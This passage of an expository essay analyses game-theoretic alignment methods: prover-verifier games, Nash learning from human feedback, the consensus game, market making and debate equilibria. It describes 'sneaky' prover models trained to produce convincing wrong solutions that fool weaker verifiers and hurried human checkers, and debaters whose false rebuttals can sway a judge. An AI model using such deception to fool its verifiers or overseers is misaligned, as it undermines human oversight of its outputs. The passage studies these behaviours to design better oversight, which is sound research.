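This is the one-statement debate in the theory of Irving and colleagues. For example, suppose $V$ accepts a number $x$ if the message $z$ is a divisor of $x$ greater than 1 and less than $x$. Then $L_V$ is the set of composite numbers. $V$ accepts 27 if the message is 3, but no message makes it accept 29, which is prime.

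Completeness and soundness hold automatically for $L_V$, because a question belongs to $L_V$ exactly when some message makes $V$ accept it. $V$ can be wrong only about a different set that its designer intended. For example, if a programmer mistakenly let $z$ equal $x$, $V$ would accept every whole number above 1, and $L_V$ would be exactly that set.

Matters are less simple if the verifier makes random choices and exchanges several messages with the prover. Each question then has a highest acceptance probability,

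$$a_V(x) = \max_P\, \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P],$$

where $P$ ranges over all possible provers. A well-known example concerns two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they are genuinely different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are genuinely different, a strong enough prover can always tell, so the acceptance probability is 1. If they are the same apart from the names, the prover can only guess, so it is one half.

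No pair of graphs falls between these two values, so the verifier defines the set of pairs that are genuinely different. It can also find out which pairs belong to the set by repeating the test. Over seven rounds, a prover making a false claim has less than a 1% chance of guessing right every time.

A verifier could ignore the prover and accept each whole number $x$ from 0 to 100 with probability $x$%. Every number would have an exact acceptance probability, but the verifier wouldn't determine which numbers count as accepted. Counting only those with a probability above 50% would also be an exact definition, but the threshold would be an extra choice, and it would take about 54,000 runs to tell 50 from 51 with 99% reliability. The undetermined sentences of independence-friendly logic are similar.

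Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use the standard condition that rules such cases out. In a valid proof system, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, it accepts with probability at most $\epsilon_s$, whatever the prover does. The two errors must satisfy

$$\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1,$$

which leaves a gap between the lowest acceptance probability for a yes and the highest for a no.

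### Equilibria when the verifier can make mistakes

The theorem of Anil and colleagues requires a verifier that is never fooled. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this is a severe limit, because such a verifier can settle only questions in NP, however many messages it exchanges with the prover. If the verifier can use randomness, occasionally make mistakes and ask follow-up questions, a single prover is enough for all of PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches with two provers.

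They also show that once errors are possible, the match between equilibria and valid proof systems breaks down. The verifier in the 2021 game minimises its average loss, and an average can hide bad performance on rare questions. Suppose there are five questions, messages make no difference, and the verifier can only choose at random among three rules:

| Question | How often it comes up | Right answer | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
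|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 20% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 5% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5% | No | Yes | No | No |

If the verifier uses B and C half the time each, it always accepts questions 1 and 4 and accepts the others at most half the time. This is a valid proof system with a gap of one half, and the verifier's average loss is 0.4 bits. But it is not an equilibrium, because the verifier can reduce its loss to 0.26 bits by using A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. That mix is the equilibrium, but it is not a valid proof system, because the verifier accepts question 4, where the answer is yes, only 40% of the time, and question 5, where the answer is no, 60% of the time.

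Hammond and Adam-Day show with an example that a valid system can fail to be an equilibrium. Their example of an equilibrium that is not a valid system is mistaken, because the prover could do better by sending 1 instead of 3 on one of the inputs. Their conclusion is still correct, as the five questions above show.

Their remedy is to judge both players by the worst case. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any question with the answer yes, and $\epsilon_s$ its highest on any question with the answer no. The losses become

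$$\mathcal L_v = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad \mathcal L_p = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s.$$

In the example, the verifier's loss is now 0.5 if it uses B and C equally, and 1.2 if it uses the mixture that was better on average. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, if a valid proof system exists, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

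The theorem uses approximate equilibria, with the tolerance set so that the verifier plays well enough whenever $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s$ is below 1, the condition that defines a valid proof system. A verifier that accepts every true claim and 99% of false ones therefore qualifies. The theorem mostly restates this gap condition in the language of games, though it does confirm that these losses give the players the right incentives.

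The paper proves a similar equivalence for two provers who can plan together beforehand but can't communicate while the verifier questions them. Two such provers can prove claims in an even larger class, NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long. For zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true, the paper proves only one direction, that every approximate equilibrium of a suitable game is a valid zero-knowledge proof. All of these theorems start from a given set of questions whose answer is yes, and the losses depend on that set.

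Hammond and Adam-Day also tested the games on short Python programs, some of which contained a subtle bug that a language model had inserted. GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The games with several rounds of questions improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, changing the training method also made the verifier much more accurate without any prover, so some of that improvement may have come from the training method.

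### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a prover-verifier game to make language models write solutions that people can check. The prover wrote a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and the verifier estimated whether the final answer was right. Both were models from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train as the prover.

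The prover played one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The theory requires a reward $r(v,q)$ such that

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \;\text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \;\text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

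A solution that fits the role therefore always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one gets the higher reward. The prover's reward now depends on the right answer, as the verifier's does.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky prover's errors changed during training. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15, and correctly calculated from there that her father is 75. After each round, the researchers added such solutions to the verifier's training data, so the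 prover had to find new ways to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues compared this method with training a model only to get the right answer. That model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions remained as easy to check as they were before training, but the prover achieved only about half of the gain in accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of the problems, against 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

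In a pilot study with design flaws, people also found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This suggests that what deceives a small model can also deceive a person in a hurry. The experiment covered only one set of easy problems with known answers, and its models are now several generations old.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and the verifier accepts no incorrect solution. The converse also holds. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the solutions are legible. It places no limit on the verifier's abilities, so the verifier could know every answer and look only at the last line. A page of nonsense followed by "45" would then be a perfect solution to the problem about Shawna's father. The equilibrium favours readable reasoning only if the verifier needs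 the reasoning to tell whether the answer is right.

The experiments are consistent with this. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a different reason, that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were poor, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything.

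### Translating an answer into a checkable form

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built a game on this idea. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier's task is to tell right answers from wrong ones.

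In this game, completeness means that the verifier accepts the faithful translator's solution if its answer is correct. It doesn't require the translator to be correct every time. Kim and Lee prove that in every Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's solution if that answer is right and rejects every solution with a wrong answer. Conversely, strategies with these properties form an equilibrium when combined with a suitable sneaky translator. As in the earlier theorem, the proof relies on a verifier that can classify every answer perfectly.

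Kim and Lee tested the method with small, older models on 1,024 grade-school problems. The solver was right on 57.0% of them and the translator on 56.9%, since it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover that they trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues had was right on only 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two tasks, because this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could also explain its low score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

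Suppose the solver, which is not a player in the game, gives the age of Shawna's father as 36, but the label is 45. In equilibrium, the faithful translator must also conclude that he is 36, and the verifier rejects the solution because it doesn't match the label. In the theory, the translator would gain by making this wrong answer convincing, though Kim and Lee penalised it for doing so in their experiments.

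## Preference games, consensus games and market making

Prover-verifier games need someone to supply the right answers in advance, but some other games don't. In Nash learning from human feedback, the target is a way of answering that no rival beats when people compare answers. In the consensus game, the target is an answer on which two uses of the same model agree. In market making, the target is a belief that no further argument would change.

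### Answers that no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a game between two policies. Let $\mathcal P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, with one half for a tie. Each player chooses a policy, which gives every possible answer some probability. The first player's payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer:

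$$\mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,\mathcal P(y \succ y').$$

The second player gets 1 minus this amount, so the theory of zero-sum games applies. The target is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching, and $\pi^*$ wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival.

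The more usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives each answer a score and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Scores put all answers in a single ranking, which doesn't work if people's preferences run in a circle. Suppose three equally large groups rank three vacation destinations as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
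| 1 | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |
| 2 | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
| 3 | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks the options consistently. For example, two thirds of people might prefer Alaska to Bali, two thirds Bali to Hawaii, and two thirds Hawaii to Alaska. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, and Munos and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Any policy that always names the same destination loses two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others. The equilibrium policy chooses at random, naming each destination a third of the time. Against this policy, any destination ties a third of the time and is otherwise equally likely to face the one it beats or the one it loses to. It therefore wins exactly half its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

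No other policy beats the lottery, but each destination it can pick loses to another. If the answer drawn is Alaska, two thirds of people would have preferred Hawaii. The equilibrium therefore defines a correct policy without making any of the three destinations the correct answer.

Policies can form a cycle even when answers don't. Suppose the answers are the numbers from 1 to 9 and everyone prefers larger numbers. A policy that picks at random from 2, 4 and 9 beats one that picks at random from 1, 6 and 8 in five of the nine possible pairings. That second policy beats one that picks from 3, 5 and 7, which beats the first, both by five to four. A policy that always answers 9 never loses, so this cycle doesn't lead to a lottery.

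#### Three groups of unequal size

To compare their method with scoring, Munos and colleagues consider three types of people and three answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. In every other comparison, people choose each answer half the time. Type 1 makes up $1/3 - \epsilon$ of the population, and the other two types make up $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ each.

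With $\epsilon = 1/30$, the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. In the whole population, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ with 65% of the vote, while $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$ with 67.5% each. In equilibrium, $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have probability $1/3 + \epsilon/2 = 35\%$, and $y_3$ has probability $1/3 - \epsilon = 30\%$.

A model trained on scores would always answer $y_1$, because $y_1$ has the best average result against the other answers. If type 1 were slightly more common than the other types, the model would always answer $y_2$. The equilibrium probabilities would change only slightly, and Munos and colleagues consider this near-even lottery better aligned with a divided population.

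However, the lottery doesn't represent each group in proportion to its size. Type 1 is the smallest group, and its only firm preference is for $y_2$ over $y_1$. But the lottery gives the lowest probability to $y_3$, on which type 1 has no firm view. In a cycle of three, an answer's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two, so $y_3$ gets the least because the contest between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the closest.

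### The pull of a reference policy

This game can have many equilibria. If people are evenly split between two answers, for example, every mixture of the two is unbeaten. Munos and colleagues obtain a unique equilibrium by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, such as the model before this training. Their reasons are practical. The estimates of people's preferences may be most accurate for answers like those the reference policy gives, and developers may want to stay close to a policy they know is safe. The payoff becomes

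$$\mathcal P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any positive $\tau$, this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the equilibrium as a fixed point, which in terms of probabilities is

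$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \mu(y)\, \exp\!\big(\mathcal P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

An answer's probability therefore depends on how often the reference policy gives it as well as on how often people prefer it. With only two answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of people who prefer A, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}\; e^{(p - 1/2)/\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, this gives the following results:

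| People who prefer A | Probability of A in the reference policy | Probability of A in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 10% | 45% |
| 100% | One in a million | 2% |

In the first row, people are evenly split and the reference policy alone decides the result, however small the penalty is. In the last row, everyone prefers A, but the equilibrium policy hardly ever gives it. If the reference policy never gave A, the equilibrium policy wouldn't either, because the penalty for giving it would be infinite. So if the equilibrium defines the correct answer, an answer the reference policy never gives can't be correct.

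In their survey, Cai and colleagues equate alignment with being unbeaten in comparisons and call the aligned policy "strategically stable under pairwise comparison". They derive its win rate of at least one half from the game without a penalty, but the penalty is what guarantees uniqueness, so the same policy might not have both properties. In the third row of the table, a policy that always answered A would win 55% of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. The equilibrium holds only because the penalty for always answering A is larger than the gain.

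### Unbeaten and correct

Being unbeaten is a reasonable standard for questions whose answers depend only on what people want. No alternative would have majority support against an unbeaten policy, so a critic would have to appeal to something other than people's preferences. On factual questions, a critic can easily do that by appealing to the facts. If 60% of people prefer the false answer that 27 is prime, it is the only equilibrium answer in the game without a penalty.

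The equilibrium also depends on which competing answers are available. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extend the game to whole conversations, because a chatbot that asks for more details may look unhelpful until one sees how it uses them. They point out that a policy's quality "cannot be measured on its own", only by comparison. In the vacation example, if Hawaii were not an option, Alaska would beat Bali and be the only equilibrium answer. With Hawaii available, the equilibrium policy names Alaska only a third of the time, even though people's preferences between Alaska and Bali have not changed.

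Averaging over people also discards information. Horwitz and colleagues object that an answer which some people love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. A policy that occasionally produces a catastrophic answer can also have the same average as one that never does. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with measures of risk that give more weight to bad outcomes, and prove that the resulting game also has a unique equilibrium. That equilibrium is generally a different policy from the one under averaging, so the game's designers must decide how much weight to give bad outcomes.

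Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, reject the equilibrium itself because planning for the worst possible rival may be too pessimistic. They propose starting with an answer and repeatedly replacing it with another, chosen at random but favouring answers that people prefer to the current one and that the reference policy often gives. In the long run, each answer comes up a fixed share of the time, and these shares define the aligned policy.

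This method, the Nash game with a penalty and ordinary scoring agree exactly if a single score for each answer explains all the preferences and all three use the same scale and reference policy. Small departures from a single score have almost the same effect on the Nash game and on the method of Koriyama and Liang. In the example with shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, the two differ by less than half a percentage point on every answer if the reference policy is even and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. Larger cycles can make them differ more, and people's preferences don't determine which of the two definitions to use.

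### Agreement between two uses of a model

A language model can give inconsistent answers about a fact. It may name one city when asked where Barack Obama was born, but rate a different city as more likely to be correct when asked to judge candidate answers. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses an equilibrium to reconcile the model's answers with its judgments.

The game has two players, a generator and a discriminator, and a fixed list of candidate answers. First, a coin toss decides whether the generator should aim for a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator sees the result and picks a candidate. The discriminator sees only the candidate and guesses how the coin landed. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so they have the same expected payoff:

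$$u(\pi_G, \pi_D) = \frac12 \sum_{v} \sum_{y} \pi_G(y \mid v)\, \pi_D(v \mid y),$$

where $v$ is either "correct" or "incorrect" and $y$ is a candidate answer. Nothing in this payoff refers to Obama's birthplace. The players do best if the generator names Honolulu when it should be correct and Nairobi when it should be incorrect, and the discriminator labels the cities accordingly. But they do equally well if they swap the two cities. Both then treat Nairobi as correct, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

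The discriminator can label the four candidate cities in 14 ways that use both labels. Each of these labellings is part of an equilibrium with the highest possible payoff, but only one marks Honolulu alone as correct. There are also equilibria without any agreement, in which the generator ignores the coin and the discriminator guesses blindly. These resemble the failure to coordinate in prover-verifier games.

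#### Anchoring the agreement

Jacob and colleagues add a penalty like the one in Nash learning to rule out unreasonable equilibria. Each player loses $\lambda$ times the divergence between its strategy and an initial policy taken from the language model. The generator's initial policy is based on how likely the model is to give an answer after the prompt "Answer:" compared with after "Incorrect Answer:". The discriminator's initial policy comes from asking the model whether each candidate is correct. A search procedure then adjusts both strategies over thousands of rounds.

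The penalty doesn't always remove the false equilibrium. Suppose Honolulu and Nairobi are the only candidates. Initially, the generator follows the coin correctly 60% of the time, and the discriminator labels each city correctly 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Jacob and colleagues used in their experiments, there is still an equilibrium in which both players treat Nairobi as correct about 99% of the time. If one player is almost certain to treat Nairobi as correct, the other gains more by agreeing than it loses through the penalty.

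The search procedure would still end at Honolulu, because the initial policies move its first steps in that direction. So in this example, the definition of the correct answer has to include the starting point of the search as well as the game. With $\lambda$ above 0.25, the two-city game would have only one equilibrium. Nash learning doesn't need such a threshold, because its players have opposed interests and gain nothing by settling on a shared convention.

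The answer the players agree on still depends on the model's initial policies. If both policies initially favoured Nairobi to the same extent, the procedure would end at Nairobi. Jacob and colleagues describe their goal as finding "an LM's best guess at the truth", which is more modest than defining truth.

They tested the method on LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests. The first three rows are for the model with 7 billion parameters, and the last row is for the one with 13 billion.

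| Test | Ordinary generator | Initial generator policy | Initial discriminator policy | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

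The 58.3% on ARC-Challenge exceeded the published score of a LLaMA model about nine times as large, a striking result in 2023, though all these models are now long out of date. Most of the gain came from comparing the two prompts, which raised the score from 47.3% to 56.5% before the players made any adjustments. On HHH, agreement did worse than the discriminator alone, although a different choice of penalties raised the score to 70.6%.

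There is still a good argument for using agreement as evidence, because reconciling a model's generated answers with its judgments can correct mistakes it makes only when generating, though not mistakes it makes in both. After the game, the discriminator was still wrong on about 42% of the ARC-Challenge questions, and calling those answers correct because the players had agreed on them would make the test pointless. Agreement is a better definition of what a model believes than of what is true, and even then it works only if the definition includes the model's initial leanings.

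### A belief that no argument moves

Market making, proposed in Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), again uses a human judge who hears arguments. In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer. A model $M$ predicts the probability that the judge will say yes at the end. An adversary then makes an argument meant to leave the judge's belief as far as possible from that prediction. $M$ sees the argument and predicts again, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. After training, people use $M$ to answer questions and discard the adversary.

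The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. Suppose a "yes" share costs 60 cents, and a trader with $1 to spend can change the probability of yes before the market settles. If the trader can raise it to 90%, $1 buys "yes" shares worth $1.50 on average. If the trader can lower it to 30%, $1 buys "no" shares worth $1.75 on average. The price is stable only if the trader cannot profit this way. In market making, the probability is the judge's belief, the trader changes it with arguments, and $M$ sets the price.

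Write $h(S)$ for the judge's belief after hearing a set of arguments $S$. The belief is stable if

$$h(S, a) = h(S) \quad \text{for every further argument } a,$$

and $M$ is right if it predicts this belief. Take the earlier choice between Alaska and Bali. At first the judge is 70% likely to choose Bali. The news that the judge's passport won't arrive in time lowers this to 20%, and the reply that an expedited one takes two weeks raises it to 80%. If there is nothing else to say, 80% is the stable belief. A prediction of 20% after the passport objection would give the adversary a reason to make the reply. A fully trained $M$ would predict 80% from the start, before anyone has mentioned a passport.

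The adversary must care only about the effect of its next argument, because otherwise it could get more reward by releasing information in tiny pieces. Paul Christiano had raised this objection to a similar proposal by Katja Grace, which would reward a liar for any information that changes the listener's mind. Hubinger thinks it is probably easier to check that a model doesn't plan beyond one step than that it doesn't plan beyond one debate.

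#### Stable belief as an answer

Hubinger describes the result as a kind of reflective equilibrium, the settled view that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* used as an independent standard for debate. Market making builds something close to this standard into the game. Hubinger expects it to come closer to the standard than debate does, because the belief must withstand every argument the adversary can make, not only those for the two most convincing positions.

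This is the best case that any of the three schemes offers for calling its equilibrium correct. If someone has heard every argument for and against a career change and nothing more would sway them, it is hard to find a better standard for what they should conclude. On a factual question, however, a stable belief can still be false. A prediction market on an election pays according to who wins, but this market pays according to the judge's opinion. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, describes "converting truth seeking into an equilibrium of incentives". In Hubinger's version, the incentive is to predict the judge's settled belief, so it favours the truth only if that belief is true.

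*AI safety via market making* acknowledges that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones. To reduce this risk, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate and has the adversary question saved copies of itself. This works only for lies that the questioning can reveal.

The judge might also have no stable belief. Suppose the adversary always has one new argument that would lower the judge's belief to 20% and another that would raise it to 80%. If the adversary chooses between them at random, $M$ does best to predict 50% every time. The predictions then stop changing, as the procedure requires, but the judge's belief keeps switching between 20% and 80%. Even when the judge does settle, Hubinger claims only that no single further argument would change the prediction much. Two arguments that work only in combination might still change it, unless the adversary can fit both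 into one message.

Market making also requires more of the judge than debate does. A comment on Hubinger's post considers adding up a long list when each argument can cover only two numbers. In a debate over a list of 1,000 numbers, the debaters can halve the list repeatedly, as they did when counting primes, and reach a single number after about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the adversary needs about 1,000 arguments to establish the total.

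The adversary could avoid this by citing $M$'s own predictions. Suppose the judge accepts a total for a list if it equals the sum of $M$'s totals for the two halves. If $M$ gave a wrong total for two numbers, the adversary could expose the error by adding them. $M$ therefore has to be right about pairs, then about lists of four, and so on up to the whole list.

But this works only if every citation refers to a smaller problem. Suppose the judge accepts that $9 - 4 = 6$ because $M$ predicts that $6 + 4 = 9$, and accepts that $6 + 4 = 9$ because $M$ predicts that $9 - 4 = 6$. The judge would notice the error with numbers this small, but if the calculations were too long to check, each false answer would support the other. If the judge also accepted no other kind of argument, no argument could change either belief.

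## Whether the equilibrium picks out one answer

In the subtraction example, the judge could also settle on the true pair of beliefs, that $9 - 4 = 5$ and $5 + 4 = 9$. That pair is as stable as the false one, so the game doesn't determine what 9 minus 4 is. A definition of the correct answer has to pick out one answer, or at least a definite set of acceptable ones. A game can have a unique value, unique equilibrium strategies or a unique equilibrium answer, and it can have one of these without the others.

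### Value, strategies and answers

A two-player zero-sum game always has a unique value. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies, provided the players may choose among them at random. If $p$ is Alice's strategy and $q$ is Bob's, his minimax theorem states that

$$\max_p \min_q\; u_A(p,q) = \min_q \max_p\; u_A(p,q).$$

The left side is the highest payoff Alice can guarantee herself if Bob learns her strategy before choosing his. The right side is the lowest payoff Bob can hold her to if she learns his first. The two are equal by the theorem, and this number is the value.

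These games can have more than one equilibrium, but the equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) also credits this property to von Neumann. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria of a game with value $v$. Alice's strategy $p$ guarantees her at least $v$, and Bob's strategy $q'$ holds her to at most $v$. If they play $p$ against $q'$, she gets exactly $v$ and neither can do better, so $(p,q')$ is also an equilibrium. Alice and Bob therefore don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) adds that mixing two equilibria at random gives another, so there is either one or infinitely many.

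If Alice has to argue for yes and Bob for no, the value of the game determines the answer. With a fixed judge and no chance events, Alice's probability of winning under best play is either 1, which means yes, or 0, which means no. If it is 1, she may have many winning strategies, but they all lead to a yes.

In the original debate proposal, however, the debaters choose their own answers. If the rules treat them alike, the value is one half for every question. If Alice could guarantee herself more than that, Bob could guarantee himself as much by using her strategy, and their chances would add up to more than 1. Irving and colleagues suggest ways to make the rules symmetric, such as having both debaters speak at the same time or playing each debate twice with the order swapped. Since "Is 27 prime?" and "Where should I go on vacation?" then have the same value, we have to look for the answer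 in the strategies.

Kovařík and Carey show how to do this by working out the value of the argument that would follow each pair of answers. These values form the payoff table for a simple game of choosing an answer.

### Two answers that tie

Suppose Hawaii and Bali both beat Alaska, but neither beats the other. Alice's chances of winning are then as follows:

| Alice's answer | Bob says Hawaii | Bob says Bali | Bob says Alaska |
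|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bali | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Alaska | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If Alice says Alaska with probability $a$, she wins only $(1-a)/2$ of the time against a player who always says Hawaii. An equilibrium strategy has to guarantee her at least one half, so $a$ must be zero. Any mixture of Hawaii and Bali guarantees one half, so every such mixture is an equilibrium strategy for either player, and the equilibrium doesn't pick out one answer.

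A tie may be the right result for a question about where to vacation, because two destinations can be equally good, but it is a bad result for a question of fact. If "27 is prime" and "27 is not prime" tied, then under the constitutive reading either both would be correct or the question would have no answer.

Brandl and Brandt point out that almost all zero-sum games have only one equilibrium. If Hawaii won 50.1% of its debates with Bali, for example, Hawaii would be the only equilibrium answer. But "almost all" refers to games whose payoffs can be any number. When the judge's rule is deterministic and the debaters draw lots for who speaks first, each payoff in the table is 0, 1/2 or 1. Two answers tie whenever the winner depends on who speaks first, so ties could be common.

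### Debates without ties

Suppose that for any two different answers, one always beats the other. Mathematicians call such a set of results a tournament. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) scores the game as $+1$ for naming the winning answer, $-1$ for naming the losing one, and 0 if both players name the same answer. According to *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023), two groups of researchers independently proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

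There is a short proof. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both equilibrium strategies, and keep only the $m$ answers that at least one of them uses. Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, each of these answers scores exactly 0 on average against $p$, and also against $q$. If $G$ is the table of scores for these answers, then

$$Gp = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad Gq = 0.$$

$G$ has zeros on its diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else. If $m$ were even, the determinant of $G$ would be odd and therefore not zero, so the only solution of $Gx = 0$ would be $x = 0$, which is not a strategy. So $m$ must be odd. Removing one answer then leaves an even-sized table with a non-zero determinant, which means all solutions of $Gx = 0$ are multiples of one another. The probabilities in $p$ and in $q$ each add up to 1, so $p = q$.

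By the same reasoning, the equilibrium always gives positive probability to an odd number of answers. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium picks only that answer. Otherwise the equilibrium is still unique, but it is a lottery over three or more answers, like the lottery over three destinations in Nash learning from human feedback.

A theorem of Brandl's gives the odds if a coin toss decided each contest between two answers. The chance that one of $n$ answers would be the sole equilibrium answer is

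$$\frac{n}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

which is 75% for three answers, 31% for five and 2% for ten. Real verdicts are not coin tosses, and if the truth beats every rival before a given judge, it is the only equilibrium answer. But the theorem about tournaments doesn't guarantee this, so it has to come from the judge. A unique answer may also be false, as in the example of the ten switches, where the only equilibrium answer was about 3% although all the switches were on.

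### Rebuttals that never run out

Whether the true answer beats the others depends partly on how long arguments can continue. The AI alignment researchers Abram Demski and Rohin Shah discussed this in the comments on Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski assumes that if a proposal is bad, someone can explain why to a person. He calls such an explanation a defeater and assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too.

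In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI system recommends a kitten. Another objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts, and the second concedes.

Shah argues that honesty is the only equilibrium if arguments end soon enough. Suppose every dishonest claim has an honest rebuttal, and no chain of rebuttals is longer than six statements. In a debate of ten statements, the honest player can always reach a claim that the opponent cannot rebut, so by backward induction the honest player wins.

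But if every claim, true or false, has a further rebuttal that convinces the judge, whoever speaks last wins. If Alice opens a debate of ten statements, Bob wins whatever either of them says, and if there are eleven, Alice wins. Every answer is therefore part of some equilibrium. The game still has a value, but it depends on the number of statements, not on the question.

Shah concludes that in this case no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players know only that they can make statements and that each statement has a rebuttal, which is equally true of honest and dishonest statements. Demski agreed, but he still thinks honest rebuttals may be much easier to find than dishonest ones, so training might lead to the honest equilibrium even if others exist.

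That is a reasonable hope for a training method, but it doesn't help the definition, because best play includes finding every convincing rebuttal, however hard to find. If Demski is right that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could rebut anything, the equilibrium picks out a single answer only when the players are not too capable. As a practical test, Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. If the judge is still switching sides near the end, the debate isn't working.

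#### The dispute over zero-sum scoring

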